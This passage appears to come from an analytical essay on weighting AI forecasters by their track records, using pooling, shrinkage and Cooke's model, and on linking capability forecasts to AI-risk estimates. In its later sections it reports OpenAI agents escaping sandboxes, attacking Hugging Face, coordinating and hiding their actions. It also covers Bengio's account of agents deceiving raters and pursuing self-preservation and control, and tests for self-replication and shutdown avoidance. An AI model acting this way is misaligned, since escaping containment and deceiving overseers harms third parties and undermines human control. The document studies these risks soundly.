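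Correlation between the outcomes also makes our starting opinion matter more. Suppose a reader began by trusting the superforecasters four times as much as the experts. If the outcomes were independent, the reader should now favour the experts by 16 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the odds for the experts are only 1.3 to 1. If there was just one surprise, the reader should still slightly prefer the superforecasters.

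Even 2.8 to 1 overstates the experts' general advantage, because we picked these four questions after learning that the experts had done better on them. Over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the same calculation on the full set would probably give odds much closer to even. The two groups also don't correspond to the symbolic and connectionist schools, so we shouldn't use these weights to favor connectionists over symbolic researchers.

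### A school that gave no probabilities

Most famous claims about neural networks came without a probability, so we have to supply one. We also need a rival forecast of the same event, since a likelihood ratio compares two forecasts. Multiplying one school's results on its favourite questions by the other's results on different questions gives a meaningless number.

We can use Marcus's denial that GPT-5 would arrive in 2024, because a prediction market had given its arrival a 76 per cent chance two months earlier. If we translate his denial as a 5 per cent chance of arrival, he gave what happened a 95 per cent chance and the market gave it 24 per cent, a ratio of 4.0 in his favour. The second column of the table below shows how this ratio changes if we translate his denial as a different probability. The third column shows an invented case in which a forecaster denies that something will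 happen, a rival puts it at 50 per cent, and it happens.

| Chance we assign to a denied event | Ratio for Marcus on GPT-5 | Ratio against a denial that fails | Three such failures, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The probability a scorer assigns to a verbal forecast has little effect on the credit for a hit, but it almost entirely determines the penalty for a miss. A scorer who wants the symbolic school to look hopeless can do it by reading every "cannot" as a 1 per cent chance. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the three failures, the range is wide, from about 2 to 1 to 350 to 1.

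We can allow for the chance that we have misread a forecaster by averaging over the possible readings. If there is a 90 per cent chance that "cannot" meant 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it was rhetoric from someone who thought the odds were even, the probability to use is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 per cent. The ratio against a failed denial then falls from 50 to 8.5. Whatever rule we choose has to apply to confident optimists too. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would beat radiologists within five years, and that should reduce his weight as much as a failed "cannot" reduces a critic's. If the verdict on a school depends on whether we read its claims as 30 per cent or 5 per cent, its record is too vague to judge it by.

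### Two ways to average

The weighted average above is a *linear pool*. The main alternative, the *logarithmic pool*, averages on the scale of odds:

odds = (odds_A)^w · (odds_B)^(1 − w)

With equal weights, forecasts of 70 and 20 per cent give 45 per cent in the linear pool and 43 per cent in the logarithmic pool, so the choice of pool barely matters. It matters a great deal when one forecaster is nearly certain. If one says 50 per cent and the other says 1 per cent, the linear pool gives 25.5 per cent and the logarithmic pool about 9 per cent. If the second forecaster says zero and has any weight above zero, the logarithmic pool gives zero, whatever the first one says.

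The linear pool is therefore safer for combining the two schools, since one of them has so often said "cannot". It also fits the way we calculated the weights. But its combined forecast is never more confident than the most confident individual forecast. If two people start from even odds, collect separate evidence and each arrive at 80 per cent, the correct combined forecast is 94 per cent, but both pools give 80. This is a small loss for AI forecasts, because both schools mostly look at the same published results.

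### When unequal weights beat a plain average

Economists have been combining forecasts for more than fifty years, and their experience is a reason to be wary of elaborate weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and finds wide agreement that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple average of several methods came third on yearly data.

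The reason is easiest to see with two forecasters who have no systematic bias. Let their typical errors be σ₁ and σ₂, with a correlation of ρ between the errors. The best weight for the first forecaster is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the second forecaster's typical error is 20 per cent larger than the first's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for the first is 68 per cent, which makes the average squared error only 4 per cent smaller than with equal weights. But we have to estimate the weight from past results. If a short run of luck leads us to give the better forecaster only 20 per cent, the squared error is 27 per cent larger than with equal weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits the economists Smith and Wallis with this explanation, that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy by more than the weighting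 improves it.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points out that weights fitted to past data can fail when the process behind the data shifts. AI has had several such shifts, including the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. When we are unsure which forecaster is better, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) suggests assuming equal expected performance as a plausible default.

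The best evidence for unequal weights comes from Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for risk studies in fields such as nuclear safety. Analysts first ask experts to estimate quantities from their own field whose true values the analysts know or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below these 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that two scores determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the true values match those percentages. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be informative.

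In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They weighted the experts by their performance on 80 per cent of the test questions and checked the weights on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that bad luck was an unlikely explanation.

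They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel a thousand times, which creates imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

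However, the check used the same kind of score that the method is designed to improve, and the gain in ordinary accuracy was smaller. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights brought the answers much closer to the truth than averaging their middle values did. Adding performance weights then reduced the typical error by only about another 12 per cent. The weights could also be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven of the eight experts who ever received any weight could go from having none of it to having all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

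Cooke and colleagues also show why it matters how we combine ranges, and this applies directly to dates for advanced AI. Suppose one researcher is 90 per cent sure that a given machine will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90 per cent sure it will arrive between 2047 and 2049. Averaging the endpoints gives 2037 to 2039, which both consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the probabilities keeps both original periods as possibilities.

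The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Performance weights help when experts differ a lot in skill and have all answered a good set of test questions. The AI field mostly lacks such a set, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among its main weaknesses. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than five times as much as switching from the least accurate group to the most accurate one would have. A reader with time for only one improvement would therefore do better to consult more forecasters than to rank them.

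### Shrinking a short record

A compromise between equal and unequal weights is to move each person's score part of the way towards the group's average. This is *shrinkage*. If someone has an average score of *x* over *n* forecasts, and the group's average is *g*, the adjusted score is

s = (n · x + k · g) / (n + k)

Here *k* is the number of forecasts at which the person's own record and the group's average count equally. In theory, it equals the variance in one person's scores across forecasts divided by the variance in real skill across people, so it is large when luck affects scores more than skill does.

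Suppose *k* is 36, the group's average Brier score is 0.25, and a critic of neural networks has made ten forecasts with an average score of 0.40, which looks much worse. The critic's adjusted score is (4 + 9)/46, or 0.28. If we split the weight between this critic and an average member of the group in inverse proportion to their scores, the average member gets 62 per cent using the raw scores but 53 per cent using the adjusted ones. If the ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two independent forecasts, and the split is about 51 to 49. With 100 independent forecasts at the same average, the critic's adjusted score would be 0.36, which would justify a meaningfully lower weight.

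Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same form in betting. A trader who stakes only a fraction of the recommended amount behaves like one who stakes the full amount but whose probability lies between the first trader's and the market's. The fraction can be read as the first trader's share of the total evidence.

Public records can also encourage people to copy the best performers, a problem shrinkage doesn't fix. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of researchers estimating the bias of a coin, each with a different amount of random error in their reasoning. They could all see one another's records. When they also adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records, the community became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the views of a few people. If AI forecasters move towards whoever did best last year, their agreement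 will be weaker evidence that they are right.

### Discounting the person or the school

We can account for a person's school by shrinking their score towards the school's average, and the school's average towards that of all forecasters. The school then matters most for somebody with no record, since we have almost nothing else to go on besides the forecast itself, and hardly matters for somebody with a long one.

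The effect of a researcher's school on the weight of their forecasts should depend on how much schools differ in accuracy. Among the experts Tetlock studied, political beliefs barely predicted accuracy, which suggests starting with a small effect. Variation within a school also seems large. Hinton was too optimistic about radiology and LeCun was too pessimistic about language models, so a single discount for "connectionists" couldn't correct both errors.

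Judging schools instead of individuals may make sense. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that scientific paradigms and other worldviews often can't be merged into a single set of probabilities. He would give each worldview some weight, work out what to do under each, and look for a plan that combines the answers. That may work well for a funder who can divide a budget, but someone who needs a probability still has to combine the forecasts.

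In a reply to Ngo, John Wentworth, another AI researcher, argues that worldviews are usually local, meaning that each supports strong predictions about a few things and weak ones about everything else. This fits the two schools. The symbolic thesis implies a strong prediction about whether a network trained on short examples will handle longer ones, but almost nothing about OpenAI's revenue. If we discount a school at all, we should discount only the forecasts that rest on its central claim. Marcus's forecast of price wars didn't rest on a theory of variables, so that theory's failures are no reason to doubt the forecast.

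### Counting a commitment twice

A symbolic researcher who gives some achievement a 5 per cent chance because they think neural networks lack variables has already included that belief in the forecast. If the same belief made their earlier forecasts wrong, their track record has already lowered their weight. Lowering it again because they are "symbolic" would penalize the same fault twice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the logic with a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night makes slippery pavement more likely, but once we know that the sprinkler is running, the time of day adds no information. Similarly, if a researcher's school affects accuracy only through habits that show up in their record, a long enough record makes the school irrelevant. When the record is short, the school still adds some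 information. Shrinkage accounts for this automatically by reducing the school's influence as the person's own forecasts accumulate.

The size of the error depends on the example. With odds of 5.3 to 1 and the invented forecasts of 70 and 20 per cent, doubling the odds against the lower forecaster because of their school would raise the combined forecast from 62 to 66 per cent. That change is modest, but some readers also reduce the forecaster's weight because of their tone, and then again because they are popular with people the reader distrusts.

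Forecasters may have already adjusted their forecasts towards other people's views. A critic who privately thinks something has a 5 per cent chance might publish 15 per cent out of respect for people who disagree. Ngo distinguishes the private estimate from the adjusted one, and warns that readers who reward adjusted estimates will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. It is worth finding out which of the two a forecast is before adjusting it.

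The opposite mistake is to count a shared commitment once for every person who holds it. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/*ρ* as the group grows. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand members of a school are worth no more than two independent forecasters.

### Records on other kinds of task

The tournament's experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on carbon capture, so a good record may not carry over from one subject to another. Accuracy also varies within AI. Marcus was right about hallucinations and wrong about common sense, and Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write a growing share of Anthropic's code but got the date wrong.

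We can allow for this by raising the odds to a power *t* between 0 and 1, where 1 means the record carries over completely and 0 means not at all. If the odds from benchmark questions are 5.3 to 1 and we want a forecast about business adoption, *t* might be 0.5. The odds become 2.3 to 1, and the combined forecast in the invented example falls from 62 to 55 per cent. Choosing *t* takes judgement, but leaving it out is the same as setting it to 1.

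Cooke's method avoids most of the problem by drawing its test questions from the field in which the experts will give advice. This is rarely possible with AI forecasters' records, so the next best option is to keep separate tallies for what systems can do, how reliably they do it, when they will do it and how widely people will use them. It also helps to compare people on the same questions where possible, because questions differ in difficulty. Huang notes that a top scientist who takes on only extremely hard questions may have a worse record than a weaker colleague.

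### Correcting a bias

Cutting a person's weight is the right response to errors that go in no particular direction. If someone is reliably too low, we can do better by raising their forecasts, because a forecaster who always understates the odds by the same factor still tells us which events are more likely. A simple correction works on the odds:

corrected odds = b · (stated odds)^c

The factor *b* corrects forecasts that are consistently too low or too high, and *c* corrects overconfidence. If a critic gave 10 per cent to each of 20 comparable events and six of them happened, *b* should be about 4, which raises the critic's next forecast of 10 per cent to about 30 per cent. With *c* at 0.5 and no other correction, a forecast of 95 per cent becomes 81 per cent, and one of 5 per cent becomes 19 per cent.

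This choice was central to a 2022 argument about Yudkowsky's forecasts. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected forecasts he considered dramatic and overconfident, and said openly that he had chosen bad ones. He concluded that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other capable people who had spent a long time on the subject. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but preferred to correct for that and still give his estimates a large weight.

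In Ngo's illustration, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent confident in a few key claims and other researchers are 10 per cent confident. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent and gives it a weight of 30 per cent, which makes the combined figure 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 per cent. Keeping the 90 per cent but cutting the weight to 5 per cent would give 14 per cent. Ngo keeps the weight high because he thinks people who open up a subject make more mistakes than those who wait for others to do it. Garfinkel replied that being an innovative thinker and having trustworthy probabilities are separate qualities. He is right if we want a probability, but Ngo's point matters more when we are deciding which ideas to examine.

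The correction is useful only if it is stable, and in AI it often hasn't been. Anyone who delayed the later dates in *AI 2027* to match the slower pace of 2025 would have been surprised in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project estimated that one measure was ahead of the scenario. Connectionists in the 2010s were too optimistic about radiology and self-driving cars, but many forecasters who expected scaling to work were too cautious about mathematics in 2025. A correction fitted to one period or subject could easily make the next forecast worse. Shrinkage is safer unless a dozen or more comparable forecasts err in the same direction.

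### Judging the arguments directly

When a researcher gives an argument, some people would examine the argument and ignore the researcher's track record, since an argument is equally good or bad whoever makes it. Yudkowsky defends a version of this view. He argues that the truth of a claim affects which arguments are available, and those arguments affect what experts believe, so someone who fully understands the arguments has little left to learn from the experts' opinions.

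A researcher's track record doesn't matter when a reader can check every step of the argument. Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity is as reliable as its proof, and their later mistake about multilayer networks doesn't weaken it. But Yudkowsky argues that we can never eliminate reliance on authority completely. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and some steps depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire.

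Most arguments about what networks will do include steps that readers can't easily check. In 2023, a reader could have confirmed the algebra in LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, but few could have tested its assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Several earlier proofs that networks must fail had also depended on an assumption that didn't hold for later networks. A reader who knew that record would have had reason to be less than fully confident in LeCun's conclusion, even without knowing which assumption was wrong.

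## What a record on capabilities says about forecasts of AI risk

Readers often carry their verdict on someone's capability forecasts over to another question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. To find out how much of the verdict should carry over, we can split a risk forecast into three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) · P(H given C) · P(F given C and H)

C means that AI with some dangerous capability arrives by a given date, H means that the AI acts harmfully or that people misuse it, and F means that safeguards fail to stop the harm.

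Suppose a critic of neural networks puts the chance that the capability arrives at 10 per cent, and the chances of the other two steps to catastrophe at 30 and 40 per cent. Multiplying the three gives a 1.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The critic's past forecasts of capabilities were too low, so we raise the 10 per cent to 30, which triples the chance of catastrophe to 3.6 per cent. A poor record on benchmarks is no direct reason to change the other two figures, so even if the capability were certain to arrive, the chance of catastrophe would be only 12 per cent.

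The early arrival of a capability can be an indirect reason to raise a forecast of risk, because it leaves people less time to build safeguards. A critic who accepts this might raise their estimate of the chance that safeguards fail from 40 to 60 per cent, which would make the result 5.4 per cent.

A single chain of three factors is also too simple, because there are several routes to disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates misuse from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend, and from systemic risks such as extreme concentration of power, which don't require any one system to misbehave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an illustrative scenario for superforecasters with four component probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them all gives 0.02 per cent, but the scenario's total is 0.38 per cent. The numbers fit if either of two components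 would be enough: 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.0038. So a forecaster who considers one more route can have a much higher estimate without expecting AI to be any more capable.

### Agreement on capability, disagreement on catastrophe

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report the median forecasts for 2100:

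| By 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation | 0.12% | 20% |

The sceptics were slightly more confident that powerful AI would arrive. Dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of powerful AI gives a chance of catastrophe, given powerful AI, of about 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned group. These estimates are rough because a group's two medians may come from different people, but almost all of the disagreement must lie in the later factors. The participants found that progress on many AI capabilities would do little to change their minds.

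Capability still matters for forecasts of more advanced AI, because the groups disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every domain. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A record of underestimating AI is a reason to doubt the later date, though that date also depends on how much control people choose to hand over to AI.

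### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

Superforecasters were further off than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The tournament also included questions about risks up to 2100, in which a catastrophe means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
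| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had tended to give higher or lower estimates than others, we would have a reason to adjust our own in the same direction.

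The test was weak, however. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and those answers came within three years, while the risk forecasts run for 78. Many of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. A short test also hides real correlations, because luck affects the scores:

r_observed = r_true · √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If reliability was 0.25, which is a guess, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that could be distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people.

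More questions of the same kind might not help much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. A less damning explanation is that a theory can predict ordinary years followed by a disaster. Either way, two people who make the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same score, and the likelihood ratio between them will be 1, however much their forecasts for 2100 differ.

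As a substitute for accuracy, the institute also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who did this best gave lower estimates for every source of risk. But this may only show that they were close to the consensus. A reader pointed out in the comments on the announcement that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

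The risk estimates are also less solid than they look. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, but nobody had tested them. In addition, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

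### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on the same incident

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A researcher's school therefore doesn't determine their view of the danger.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had broken out of their sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and considers such incidents totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He is not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

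Hinton sees the same attack as a warning. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he pointed out that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then hid what they had done. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide, which might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. He added that a really smart system would realise nobody wanted that, but one much smarter than us might still take control because that is how to get things done. He wants the government to have independent evaluators test the models.

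Hinton and LeCun describe the agents' behaviour in almost the same way. Hinton said the "main concern" of current systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and LeCun's phrase was "exactly what they've been asked to do". They disagree about whether companies will contain such systems and whether greater intelligence makes them more dangerous. LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have helped. But OpenAI disclosed in September that some further break-outs had happened after it added safeguards, so companies won't necessarily prevent break-outs that are preventable.

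In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes this behaviour to training. He explains that reinforcement learning produces systems that behave as if rewards were still coming after training has ended. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system can come to pursue them without being asked. Developers also reward answers that human raters approve of, which a system can achieve by flattering or deceiving the raters. He expects that such behaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

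In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Bengio argued that an AI trained to make honest predictions could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He therefore puts H high for present methods and much lower for his own, although both use neural networks. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice and fear that the design will come too late.

LeCun's doubts about language models may partly explain why he is calm about AI risk, but they can't fully explain it, because he expects another kind of network to succeed where language models fail.

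Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk may affect researchers' forecasts more than their school does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain LeCun's lack of concern well, because he has argued about these risks in public for years.

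### Marcus's case for a pause

Gary Marcus has spent decades arguing that neural networks are less capable than their builders believe, yet he wants to stop companies from building the current kind. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) summed up his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", where p(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity. He considers extinction unlikely because people are resilient and spread across the globe, an argument he had made in a 2025 book review. But he worries about AI-designed pathogens, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

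He thinks the machines are too unreliable, not too smart, and that we are quickly giving them more power to affect the world. He wants a pause until they are trustworthy. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he argued that making companies pay for the damage they cause is no substitute for regulating them.

Correcting a forecast like this for past pessimism about capabilities can lower the estimated risk. Suppose someone gives capable AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent if it arrives and 10 per cent if we are left with weak, unreliable systems. The total chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.5 per cent. Raising the chance of capable AI to 30 per cent lowers the total to 8.5 per cent. Marcus has published no such figures, and he doubts that more capable language models would be reliable. If they aren't,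 the correction would not lower his forecast.

His argument for a pause also rests on his forecasts about reliability, which have been his best. He was wrong about common sense and about the wall, but right that hallucinations would persist. His proposed remedy is weaker. He wants developers to make determinism their central aim, and notes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website unexpectedly. But a deterministic program can give the same wrong answer every time, and route planners did not have the goals or access that OpenAI's agents had.

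### From underestimating networks to underestimating danger

The claim that critics who underestimated neural networks must also underestimate the danger depends on three premises: the critics' risk estimates are low, they are low because the critics expect weak systems, and stronger systems are more dangerous.

All three hold to some extent for the tournament's superforecasters. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, but at more than 1.5 per cent if human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Since they had underestimated AI on all four benchmarks, readers have good reason to move the original estimate somewhat towards the higher figure.

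The second premise fails for the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, who put the chance of powerful AI at 90 per cent. They thought the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard, and that society would respond to the danger. The premise also fails for Marcus, whose low estimate of the chance of extinction comes from a belief about people. His estimate for lesser catastrophes isn't low.

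### From being right about networks to being right about catastrophe

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings about AI have public influence in large part because both men succeeded with neural networks. That success supports the warnings only if the knowledge that made them right about networks also helps them predict how AI systems will behave and how well people will control them, and if people with that knowledge tend to reach similar conclusions. LeCun has much the same record of success with networks but disagrees with the warnings, so we can't use that record to decide which of the three to believe.

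Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, identifies three open questions on which the risk of extinction depends: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Expertise in training networks is relevant to the first question, so Bengio's account of reinforcement learning deserves extra weight. That expertise is much less relevant to whether an AI could defeat armies and governments, or to what legislators will do after a serious accident.

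Hinton understood the networks when he made his forecast about radiologists, but institutions slowed the change far more than he expected. Institutions could also slow a dangerous technology, or be equally slow to regulate it, so we can't infer from his mistake whether his current estimate of AI risk is too high or too low.

### What would count as a record on risk

A record on risk needs dated forecasts of things that AI systems or their users will do. Forecasts of extinction can't provide such a record, because nobody would be left to score the correct ones, and the incorrect ones reveal less about the forecaster than they seem to. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* describes a BBC interview of September 2026 in which Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, though very hard to estimate. If we are all alive in 2036, someone who said 10 per cent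 will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance, and someone who said 0.1 per cent will have given it 99.9 per cent, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster will be only 1.11.

Confident forecasts are easier to score. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He was wrong, and that should lower the weight given to dates he predicts confidently. But his forecast was about nanotechnology rather than AI, and the reviewer correctly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

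Some warnings about AI behaviour have come true. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says there is now evidence for several concerns that were only theoretical until the past year. They include deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise, for example, that someone is testing it. People who predicted these behaviours deserve credit, but less than they would for giving dates and probabilities. Their success is evidence about whether systems will act harmfully, but not about whether safeguards will fail on a catastrophic scale.

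The best test so far comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who asked both groups what events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the strongest was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI had developed abilities such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Even so, the researchers expected that learning whether evaluators had found such abilities would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

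A fuller record would include many smaller questions, such as whether an agent will copy itself outside its developer's systems without instructions by the end of 2027. The forecasters would need to agree beforehand on who judges the outcome and how to score a question if a company keeps an incident secret. Otherwise a rise in reported incidents could reflect better monitoring or more honest companies. Most recent statements about risk are hard to score this way. For example, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports Marcus's prediction that AI will cause deaths, but the prediction has no date and no rule for deciding when AI caused a death.

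| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology destroys humanity by 2010 | Miss | |
| Hinton (2026): a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years is not unreasonable | Open | Survival until 2036 would barely count against it |
| Bengio (2026): agents' misbehaviour could become more severe unless training changes | Unscorable | "Could", with no measure of severity |
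| Marcus (2026): AI will cost lives | Unscorable | No date or rule for causation |
| Concerned group and sceptics (2023): whether evaluators find AI that replicates and avoids shutdown | Open | Due by 2030 |
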